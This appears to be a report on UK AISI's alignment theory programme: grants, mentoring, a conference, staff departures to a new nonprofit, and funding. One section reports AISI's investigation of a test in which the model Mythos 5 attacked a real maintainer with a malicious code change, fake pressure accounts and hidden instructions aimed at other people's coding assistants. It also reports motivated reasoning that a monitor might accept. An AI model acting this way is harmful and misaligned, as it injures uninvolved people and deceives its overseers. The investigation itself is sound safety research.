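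More senior people would help only if juniors felt able to talk in front of them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when executives silently watch a chat channel where junior researchers discuss their work, the researchers move the discussion to private messages.

Outsiders who wrote papers with the institute's researchers got some of the same training, though less of it. Africa, for example, was the institute's co-author on the rate-matching study, so the others worked on the problem of hidden reasoning with someone who had already written about consistency training. The alignment researchers also learned from specialists, as when Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun corrected the theorem for prover-estimator debate.

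### A sponsor for each proposal

Each shortlisted applicant to the Alignment Project got a research sponsor. AISI scheduled four weeks for applicants and sponsors to work together, from 17 September to 15 October 2025, though it said in its answers to applicants' questions that this stage typically took three weeks. In a grant programme that opened in March 2025, AISI had usually allowed two weeks (UK AISI, 2025).

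AISI chose the sponsor based on the proposal's subject, and the sponsor and applicants agreed how often to meet. The sponsor could help them narrow the question, improve the methods, think about what might go wrong and fit the budget to the work. The sponsor also checked the application a final time before the applicants submitted it. Shortlisted applicants also worked on what AISI called their "theory of change", the steps by which the research would make AI safer.

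Newcomers to alignment probably found the theory of change the hardest part to write alone. A complexity theorist, for example, might want to adapt the IP = PSPACE theorem to check an AI's advice. The mathematics could be excellent, but the theorem doesn't carry over to human judgment. A sponsor who knew the debate literature could explain this in one meeting and save the theorist months of work.

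No applicant or sponsor seems to have published an account of those weeks. The available descriptions come from AISI, and the detailed ones are plans it wrote before the stage began. Even a good account might not show how much people learned, because applicants had a strong reason to take the advice whether or not it persuaded them. They wanted up to £1 million, and sponsors had already decided who made the shortlist. An applicant could add a paragraph about human judgment because the sponsor asked for one, without seeing why it mattered.

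AISI hasn't published the number of sponsors either. If ten people shared the 101 shortlisted proposals and did nothing else, each could have spent at most two working days on a proposal. With 30 sponsors, it would have been about six days, enough to teach someone quite a lot.

### Support during a grant

Teams that won a grant kept an adviser, an expert AISI promised they could "bounce ideas off throughout the project". This typically meant a monthly call. Sponsors could arrange visits, but AISI didn't require any. A one-year grant would therefore include about 12 calls, as many meetings as a doctoral student with weekly supervision has in three months.

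The sponsor also helped AISI monitor the project. If a team couldn't finish, AISI would hold a formal review, and the funders might stop paying or ask for some of the money back unless the team had a good reason. This complicates the teaching, because a researcher whose idea has failed needs to talk it over with someone but may hesitate to do so with the sponsor, who reports on progress.

Professors probably did much of the training of new researchers, working with their own staff. AISI let teams spend grant money on doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on the project. It wouldn't pay for a full four-year doctorate, so a student who started alignment research on a one-year grant would need other money to continue.

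### The Alignment Conference

In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of the proof checker Lean about an invitation-only meeting in central London from 29 to 31 October. AISI organised it with FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and offered some travel money. Irving wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so. He thought Lean users could help by securing the software that safety depends on, or by writing safety theorems in a form a computer can check.

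In his keynote, dated 28 October in the written version, Irving asked the audience to plan for superintelligence without treating it as magic. He described a system that works much faster than people, is even harder to interpret than today's models, and has better intuitions than people in many fields, while human intelligence stays roughly the same.

He then borrowed an idea from Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist who in 1995 described five worlds that we might be living in, depending on which unproved assumptions about hard problems are true. Irving gave alignment two:

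- In **Adversaria**, alignment is a security problem. Training and use put pressure on a capable system to find any gap between what people asked for and what they meant, and the system exploits it. A defence has to withstand the worst case, and one weak point can be fatal.
- In **Basinland**, alignment is a search. Training can settle into many different patterns of behaviour, as water settles into basins. If developers start close enough to a good basin, automated methods and the AI systems themselves can pull the model the rest of the way.

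If human raters misjudge one answer in a hundred, the mistake does little harm in Basinland, because the other 99 ratings pull the model towards good behaviour. In Adversaria, the system identifies which answers people misjudge and produces more of them.

Irving said that nobody knows whether we live in Adversaria or Basinland, and that how developers train and deploy AI may help decide it. He therefore favoured work that would be useful in both. Interpretability, for example, might reveal a hidden flaw in Adversaria and help to recognise a good basin in Basinland. He also wanted research questions that would help tell the two apart, such as which kinds of training produce alignment that holds up under pressure, though he conceded that these questions might not yet be precise enough.

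This was a good way to introduce the subject to a mixed audience. A cryptographer already thinks the way people in Adversaria must, and a physicist who studies how systems settle into stable states has a head start in Basinland. But the two worlds call for different research programmes. A partial solution may be dangerous in Adversaria because it makes people feel safe. Researchers in Basinland can combine several partial solutions into one that works, so a fund that pays for 60 partial attempts makes the most sense there.

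It is also useful in Adversaria if some of those attempts show that alignment is very hard. Irving argued that such evidence would help governments decide how much time the world needs. Theorists already value results of this kind. He later told 80,000 Hours that three of the best-known results about the P versus NP problem are proofs that certain approaches to it can't work.

He argued for recruiting outsiders because people have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. In computer science, a single idea has sometimes made an impossible-looking problem manageable, as with public-key cryptography. This is a reasonable argument for trying, but the history is selective, since many brilliant outsiders have worked on P versus NP and it is still open.

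Irving also told newcomers that the basic concepts are fuzzy and that it can be unclear how a piece of research would ever help. He asked researchers to state problems in the language of particular fields and to say explicitly what each version leaves out. He wanted more "spherical cows", physicists' joking name for models so simple that they are obviously wrong but still teach something. He said the Alignment Project should act as "glue", so that people working on one piece know how it fits with the rest.

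### A theorist's difficulty

*Theory and AI Alignment* is Scott Aaronson's write-up of a remote talk he gave on 29 October to what he called the institute's alignment workshop, evidently the same event. He probably had more experience of alignment than many theorists in the audience, but he was still struggling to find good problems. He said nearly all the recent progress had come from trying things and seeing what worked. After a few years, he had collected examples of what theorists could do but had no systematic answer. He offered his group in Texas as a "theory consulting shop" for anyone in alignment with a problem to solve.

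He was hopeful about debate but saw an obvious difficulty. The famous theorems about interactive proofs assume somebody has already stated the claim in mathematics. Nobody knows how to do this for a claim such as "this AI will be nice", and he suggested that working out how might be 90% of the problem.

One of his examples shows what theorists mean by a good problem. Take a neural network that reads 2*n* bits and produces *n* numbers. If its weights are random and the outputs behave like coin flips, a given input makes all *n* numbers negative with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs, so about 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them should make every number negative. With *n* = 10, that is about 1,000 inputs out of a million. Paul Christiano conjectured that if no input to a network makes every number negative, there is a short proof, which a computer can check quickly, that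 the network belongs to this special kind and isn't just a random one. An all-negative output stands for catastrophic behaviour, so the question is whether, when a network is safe, there is always a reason that someone could write down.

Aaronson doubts the conjecture, but he and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out which random networks it makes sense for. In some networks nearly every input gives the same output, so the outputs don't behave like independent coin flips. They proved that in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for any two different inputs become independent exactly when the function that each neuron applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The ordinary ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet this condition, but it does once a suitable constant is subtracted. The result doesn't answer Christiano's question,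 but it suggests that an undergraduate with a good supervisor can contribute once somebody has made a problem precise, which supports Irving's advice to write problems down.

The conference's effect on the people who attended is harder to judge. FAR.AI reports that 80 people attended its first alignment workshop, in 2023, but *Past Events*, its list of past meetings, doesn't include the London conference. The conference couldn't have improved anyone's proposal in the first funding round, because full applications were due about two weeks before it. It might have helped people prepare for a second round, but AISI hasn't held one.

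### Learning from a list

After Irving's notice about the conference, a Lean user named Shreyas Srinivas asked, "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving replied with links to the Alignment Project's research agenda and its page on complexity theory. Anyone with the same question could read the lists without having to ask Irving. The lists also appeared in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, on a forum that alignment researchers read, so people who never applied for a grant could use them.

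A list of problems suits readers who know the methods and need only a problem to work on. Yael Tauman Kalai's group of cryptographers is the clearest example, since they already knew more about interactive proofs than almost anyone. A new graduate could read the same post by Irving and Marshall and the suggested papers and still not know how to begin, or spend months on a version of the problem that doesn't matter.

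Staff sometimes taught the lists in person. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for almost six weeks from 3 November 2025. Its organisers thought that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start. On 11 November Lau took questions about technical AI safety from AISI's perspective, and nine days later he gave a talk on his own mathematics. These sessions offered much more contact than a list does, but they depended on AISI staff having the time.

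### Five people

**Edmund Lau** joined the institute as an employee. His doctoral work was on singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Pfau hoped would provide tests of whether training had really converged. Part of his thesis is about the shortest way to describe a model together with its data. For the models he studied, the length of that description depends on the learning coefficient, a geometric measure of how complicated the model is near its best fit. At AISI he was soon explaining the field to other mathematicians, and he played a leading role in the Alignment Project's call for learning theory. He also worked with researchers at Timaeus on extending singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which exploration hacking occurs.

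**Jiawei Li**, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, began working with the team through a joint paper. After helping to correct the prover-estimator theorem, Li designed a new debate protocol with Brown-Cohen and others. Of the five, Li has the clearest record of learning from work with the team, because the new protocol builds directly on the prover-estimator protocol's idea of stability.

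Scott Aaronson worked on quantum computing for about 25 years. He learned about alignment mainly at OpenAI, during two years' leave from his university, and spoke at AISI's conference. A three-year grant from Coefficient Giving now pays for his alignment group. So a private company and a philanthropy had provided much of the training before the institute became involved.

Yael Tauman Kalai took up a published problem and also received funding from the Alignment Project. She still designs proof systems, but some now have a human judge in place of the oracle.

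**Eva Silverstein**, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, entered the field through an AISI grant. She and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that borrows from physics, which she had developed with G. Bruno De Luca. With the grant, they are using the method for a new purpose. It isn't clear how much she needed to learn about alignment, or whether a sponsor taught her.

None of these people was a beginner. Even Lau, the most junior of those whose careers are easy to follow, arrived with a doctorate in the kind of mathematics the team wanted. For people at this level, the institute mainly translated its problems and made introductions. That may be the quickest way to get good theorems, but it is different from teaching a young researcher which problems to work on.

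### Teaching is harder to count than grants

AISI can count 60 grants and the papers that come out of them, but these counts don't measure what anyone learned. A professor who gets £450,000 may write an alignment paper this year and return to an old subject when the money runs out. The grant to John Duchi and two other Stanford professors, which Stanford MS&E announced, will pay for useful research whether or not any of them becomes an alignment researcher. A graduate student who joins such a project for a year and then stays in the field for twenty years might matter more, but wouldn't appear in a list of lead researchers.

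The five careers are also a biased sample, because each person either published something or was mentioned by an institution. The sample leaves out anyone who read the problem lists, tried for a few months and gave up, and any junior staff who found that nobody had time to advise them. The public accounts of mentoring on the team come from Irving and a job advertisement, so they reflect the views of the mentor and the employer.

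AISI has published the full list of awards, so anyone could look up what the 60 leaders had written beforehand and count how many were new to alignment. It would take more cooperation to find out how many students and postdoctoral researchers the grants paid for, how many hours the sponsors spent, who attended the conference, and how many of these people still work on alignment two years later.

The 41 shortlisted teams that didn't get a grant offer the best chance of measuring the effect of the teaching separately from the effect of the money, because they also had up to four weeks with a sponsor. If they go on to do more alignment research than applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist, the sponsors may have taught them something. But the sponsors picked them because they seemed stronger, so AISI would need to compare teams with similar first-stage scores. AISI should already have those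 scores, but theorists are slow to publish, so the comparison won't mean much for another year or two.

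## The departures of 2026 and what government can sustain

In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving announced that he would soon leave AISI, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. In *Reflections on AISI* he gave family reasons for leaving and called the institute his favourite job so far. He later told 80,000 Hours that being back in the United States was better for his partner, and that London and the Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work. He didn't complain about government, and said AISI had been less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, and only a bit more so as it grew. He planned to keep advising the institute.

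The nonprofit opened on 10 June as Sequent and had changed its name to Resolution by 10 July, when Pirate Wires published *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). Three of its seven founders, Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, came from AISI. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, the research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. More researchers joined from both organisations, but Resolution didn't name them at the launch.

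Irving moved because of his family, but that doesn't explain why his colleagues went with him. They may just have wanted to keep working together. At the launch, the founders said they hadn't joined an AI company because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm and thought safety research inside companies had narrowed to too few approaches. They made no such argument against staying in government.

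### A bigger organisation with a different plan

Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff by the middle of 2028, many of them in Berkeley. It set out to raise $100 to 150 million, and at least ten times more if the early work went well. Coefficient Giving soon granted it $160 million, slightly more than the first target. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million of this is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. The firm part alone is about three times the total funding of the Alignment Project.

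The founders want good reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will behave well. Some of those reasons might come from a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, and others from asymptotic guarantees, the kind of evidence the AISI team had already chosen. The founders plan to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then look for ways to make real training more like the assumptions. They don't expect to prove the guarantees for real neural networks.

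They listed five areas that interest them:

- scalable oversight, including debate
- learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which estimate what a model knows or how likely it is to do something rare
- game theory
- personas, the bundles of related traits that a model picks up from human writing

A handful of research directors will report to Irving, each running an area with their own staff and a good deal of freedom. He doesn't expect every area to succeed, but he told 80,000 Hours that important insights from even one could justify the whole organisation.

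All this resembles the Alignment Project's list of fields. But while the AISI team split the problem into pieces and hoped that specialists could solve them separately, Resolution's founders expect the pieces to interact and want the researchers in the same building. A debate protocol, for example, is useless if ordinary training never reaches its safe equilibrium. Complexity theorists can describe the equilibrium, but they need learning theorists to work out whether training gets there. If groups in different organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have about six exchanges.

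Pfau had already hoped that singular learning theory would help with that problem, so it makes sense for him to be in the same organisation as the people from Timaeus. If the founders are right, a grantee who works alone on one piece, with a monthly call to London, may be missing much of what matters.

### More machines and fewer beginners

Irving described the AISI team to 80,000 Hours as a bet on field-building, and Resolution as "pivoting more to the machines". Resolution's founders plan to spend heavily on AI systems that can do research. They thought this had recently become practical because coding agents had improved quickly since late 2025 and could now run experiments. Models had also begun to settle open problems in mathematics, for example by disproving Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

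Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. He said AI companies do hardly any theory because they have learned to trust experiments after decades of success. A nonprofit can therefore do something different by working on theory.

The founders also want to use theory and experiments together to filter out bad ideas. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AI systems produce 100 ideas, of which ten are good. An experiment passes all the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones, so 28 ideas survive and about 36% of those are good. If a separate theoretical check is just as selective, about 14 survive and 74% are good. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The founders cite a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that a large body of AI research might share hidden assumptions, and they say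 they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't scheming.

In line with the same plan, Resolution is looking for experienced researchers and doesn't currently intend to recruit or train people who still need a lot of mentoring. The founders acknowledged that this could leave beginners with fewer places to go, because experienced people are already scarce and Resolution will compete for them with other groups that want to start or grow. Resolution called this effect "unwelcome", because healthy sciences depend on contact between generations.

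AISI had done nearly the reverse. Pfau, for example, was still a doctoral student while he worked there. Resolution might have turned away someone like him when he started at AISI, though he may have been independent enough to qualify.

Whether the policy is wise depends mostly on how soon superintelligence arrives. Irving thinks it will most likely arrive in two or three years. On that timeline, a student who began a doctorate in 2026 would finish too late to help, and a senior researcher's hours would be better spent on research. But Irving also told 80,000 Hours that it could take ten years, and that he hoped it would. In that case, the field would be badly short of researchers by 2032 if it stopped training people in 2026.

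The policy is also in some tension with the plan for automation. According to the founders, AI systems don't yet have the best researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and people acquire it through "long experience and intensive mentorship". An organisation that needs this judgment but doesn't teach it has to hire people who learned it elsewhere. That is normal and does no harm as long as somebody else does the teaching, but AISI had been doing some of that teaching, and Resolution had just hired the person who did it.

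The founders said they were talking to organisations that focus on training, and asked for ideas about posts for younger researchers with their own research agendas. Their grant also includes a small budget for outside research and shared infrastructure for the field. None of this was yet a plan on the scale of the Alignment Project.

### What AISI kept

In the autumn of 2026, AISI's recruitment page, *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, still had a heading for an alignment group. It listed one alignment vacancy, for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks from AI agents. The page also invited research directors to express an interest, months after Irving had urged experienced people to come and do his job.

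AISI doesn't appear to have named a new chief scientist. It also hasn't said publicly who leads the alignment team now or how many people are left on it. Benjamin Hilton, head of alignment in 2025, and Marie Buhl, lead author on the debate safety case sketch, aren't among Resolution's named founders. They may have stayed at AISI, but Resolution also took on people it didn't name.

Other senior staff also left or changed roles. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up that full-time role at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, but by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell held that position. Within about four months,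 the institute lost the full-time work of its chief scientist and its chief technology officer, both for personal reasons. Every organisation has such departures, but they do more harm in one that struggles to hire senior researchers.

The departures probably affected the grantees as well. A one-year grant that began in February had about eight months left when Sequent opened, and AISI doesn't seem to have announced who advises the teams now. If Irving, Pfau or Holness-Tofts advised any of the teams, AISI had to find a replacement or ask them to continue from Resolution.

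From mid-June to late October, AISI published 18 posts on its blog. They cover cyberattacks, biological models, cheating in evaluations, software tools and work with other governments, but not debate or alignment theory. This is weak evidence that the research stopped, because the alignment team mostly published elsewhere. The blog didn't carry the debate safety case sketch or the prover-estimator paper in 2025 either. The corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate came out in July, though it completed work that had begun before the departures.

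### An attack on a stranger's software

An accident in July 2026 led to one piece of AISI's recent alignment work. The institute was testing how well AI models could hack when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It sent a malicious code change to a public software project, then created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

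Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out why. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The six researchers, all at AISI, took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone.

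After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even after 16 additions, it went on to attack in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people. Six of the seven in this part of the study did this often. Opus 5.5, the exception, may have held back partly because it suspected someone was testing its alignment. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

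Mythos 5 often justified the attack by reasoning that the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

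This is useful alignment research. It examines Irving's old worry that good behaviour on one kind of task may not carry over to another. But it is quite different from the work the team planned in 2025. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for the causes of something a model had done, whereas the debate team asked what would make a future system safe. None of the six wrote the team's main papers on debate.

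AISI had to investigate an attack that happened during its own test, and its red team had been testing models for misalignment since at least November 2025, so its incident reports don't show that it had replaced theory. Theory and incident investigation could also help each other. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that people keep those instruction files as well. Researchers could rerun the simulation with such an opponent and see whether the attacks stop.

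### Government, company or nonprofit

AISI now has to compete on pay with rich nonprofits as well as with companies. Companies can offer equity. Resolution can't match that, but it promises pay well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, and its funder, Coefficient Giving, encourages the organisations it supports to ask for larger salary budgets. Pay isn't the only thing that matters, since Irving and Leung had both worked at AI companies before they joined the government. But AISI would find it hard to replace several people like them at once.

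Nonprofit funders can also make grants very quickly. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to the final confirmation, while the Alignment Project took 23 weeks from its first application deadline to the announcement of awards. Some of that delay was justified, because AISI had to compare hundreds of applications and account for public money, whereas Coefficient Giving was judging one proposal from people with long track records.

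The companies have better **access to models** than AISI, but AISI has better access than an ordinary outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full reasoning of every model they analysed, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they ran the models without the usual filters against hacking. But without detailed information about the training process, they couldn't determine whether Mythos 5 misbehaved because of how its alignment training generalised.

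Resolution's founders expect access to the best models to get harder. These models may stay off the market for long periods, and companies may be unwilling, or even unable, to share them with a nonprofit that has weak security. The founders give this as one reason to build a large organisation, where many research groups can share the cost of good security. Even Resolution's theorists, who can prove theorems about debate without access to any model, will depend on the companies if Resolution wants the strongest models to help with the proofs.

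Companies also have the most computing power, and only they can study training at full scale. Resolution has ruled out large training runs and will spend part of its grant on smaller experiments and on AI systems that reason about research problems. The Alignment Project's free cloud computing came to at most about £83,000 per team on average. That is plenty for many experiments in cognitive science or complexity theory, but it wouldn't pay for running a large team of AI systems as researchers around the clock.

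Government is the best place from which to influence policy. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some information about risks comes only from national security agencies, and that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. AISI could present its own research and that of independent groups such as METR to another country, and get a better hearing than those groups would have had alone. Within days of starting at AISI, Irving was helping to word the safety commitments for the Seoul AI summit.

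At the end of November, for example, the directors got their main concern in front of the prime minister overnight, which few university theorists can do. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the next day he read from their letter to a committee of MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors were highly uncertain, but they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported another of their points, that nobody has reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

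It is less clear that this attention helps alignment theory. Burnham set out four principles: human control, openness by developers, independent checks and the use of AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) puts control first. Researchers could use that to argue for studying scalable oversight, but ministers could pursue control through monitoring and evaluation instead. Burnham also told the MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A minister who hears that will probably want to fund more work on cyber defence before theoretical research on debate.

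Nonprofits also have to satisfy their funders. Resolution has only one, Coefficient Giving, and almost a third of the grant is conditional. For now, Coefficient Giving's funding is growing fast. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Much of the next money may come from fortunes made in AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked this money to two stock-market listings, and Resolution hopes for donations after Anthropic's listing. State funding has also included company money, since OpenAI helped pay for the Alignment Project.

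One of the founders' main reasons for staying outside the companies was the freedom to publish bad news. They wrote that they "might need to yell" if their research shows mainly that alignment is very hard. Clark welcomed that independence in *Import AI 461*, although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies they might warn about. The founders also plan to publish quickly and openly, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm.

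AISI also has a good record on openness. It disclosed that its test had led to attacks on real people, and it published unflattering results about models from companies whose cooperation it needs. It worked with Anthropic on the investigation and gave METR the transcripts to review separately. Burnham's office published the directors' letter a day after they wrote it, but the choice was his, and another prime minister might have kept it private.

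The evidence on how open companies are is mixed. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about AI, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator wanted to publish about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. But Anthropic also published its own analysis of the Mythos 5 attack. A company can be open about one incident but not another, and outsiders have trouble telling how much it left out. Resolution and AISI both need the companies' cooperation to study their best models, so both have some reason to avoid antagonizing them.

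### Did the state lose the research or spread it?

One reading is that the state lost this line of research. Irving brought research on debate into government from industry, and when he left, he and several colleagues took it to a private organisation in California. AISI had paid for two years of work and for training its junior staff, but it couldn't keep the people. It continued its work on existing models but no longer planned another large round of alignment grants.

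On the other reading, the state spread the research by funding researchers who stayed where they were. AISI funded 60 projects, and the researchers kept their university posts when Irving moved to Berkeley. The problem lists are still public. A country that funds basic science doesn't usually expect to keep the scientists, and researchers can use a theorem about debate wherever its author works.

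The two readings lead to different expectations:

| What to watch | If the state lost the research | If the state spread it |
|---|---|---|
| New papers on debate | Nearly all have an author at Resolution or an AI company | Many come from universities, with no such author |
| Grantees when the money ends | Most go back to their old subjects | Many find other funding and continue |
| Students and postdocs on the grants | Few work on alignment two years later | A good number take jobs in the field |
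| AISI's own alignment staff | They study current models and leave theory to others | Some still do theory or guide outside theorists |

The early evidence is inconclusive. Yael Tauman Kalai's group published both of its grant-funded papers after the departures, which fits the second reading. But the group began earlier, and the grants were still new. Everything that appeared in 2026 drew on advice, problem lists or collaborations from before the departures. If the research depended on Irving's presence, its decline would show up only later.

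Resolution also makes the comparison harder to interpret. If it hired ten of the best grantees in 2027, that could be counted as a success for AISI, which found them and paid for their first work on alignment, or as a sign that the universities had lost their people to Berkeley too. It would be useful to check whether anyone in the groups they left carried on the work.

The government could also lose expertise that the field as a whole keeps. If a company argues that its system is safe because it was trained by debate, the British government will want its own staff to check the argument. Professors in eight countries can help, but they may not have security clearance or be available at short notice. Irving still advises AISI and could check the argument well, but he now runs research that the government might have to judge.

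Most of the useful evidence should arrive in 2027 and 2028. The one-year grants run out first, and project leaders will have to decide whether to apply for more alignment funding or return to their previous work. The two-year grants end in 2028, by which time Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff.
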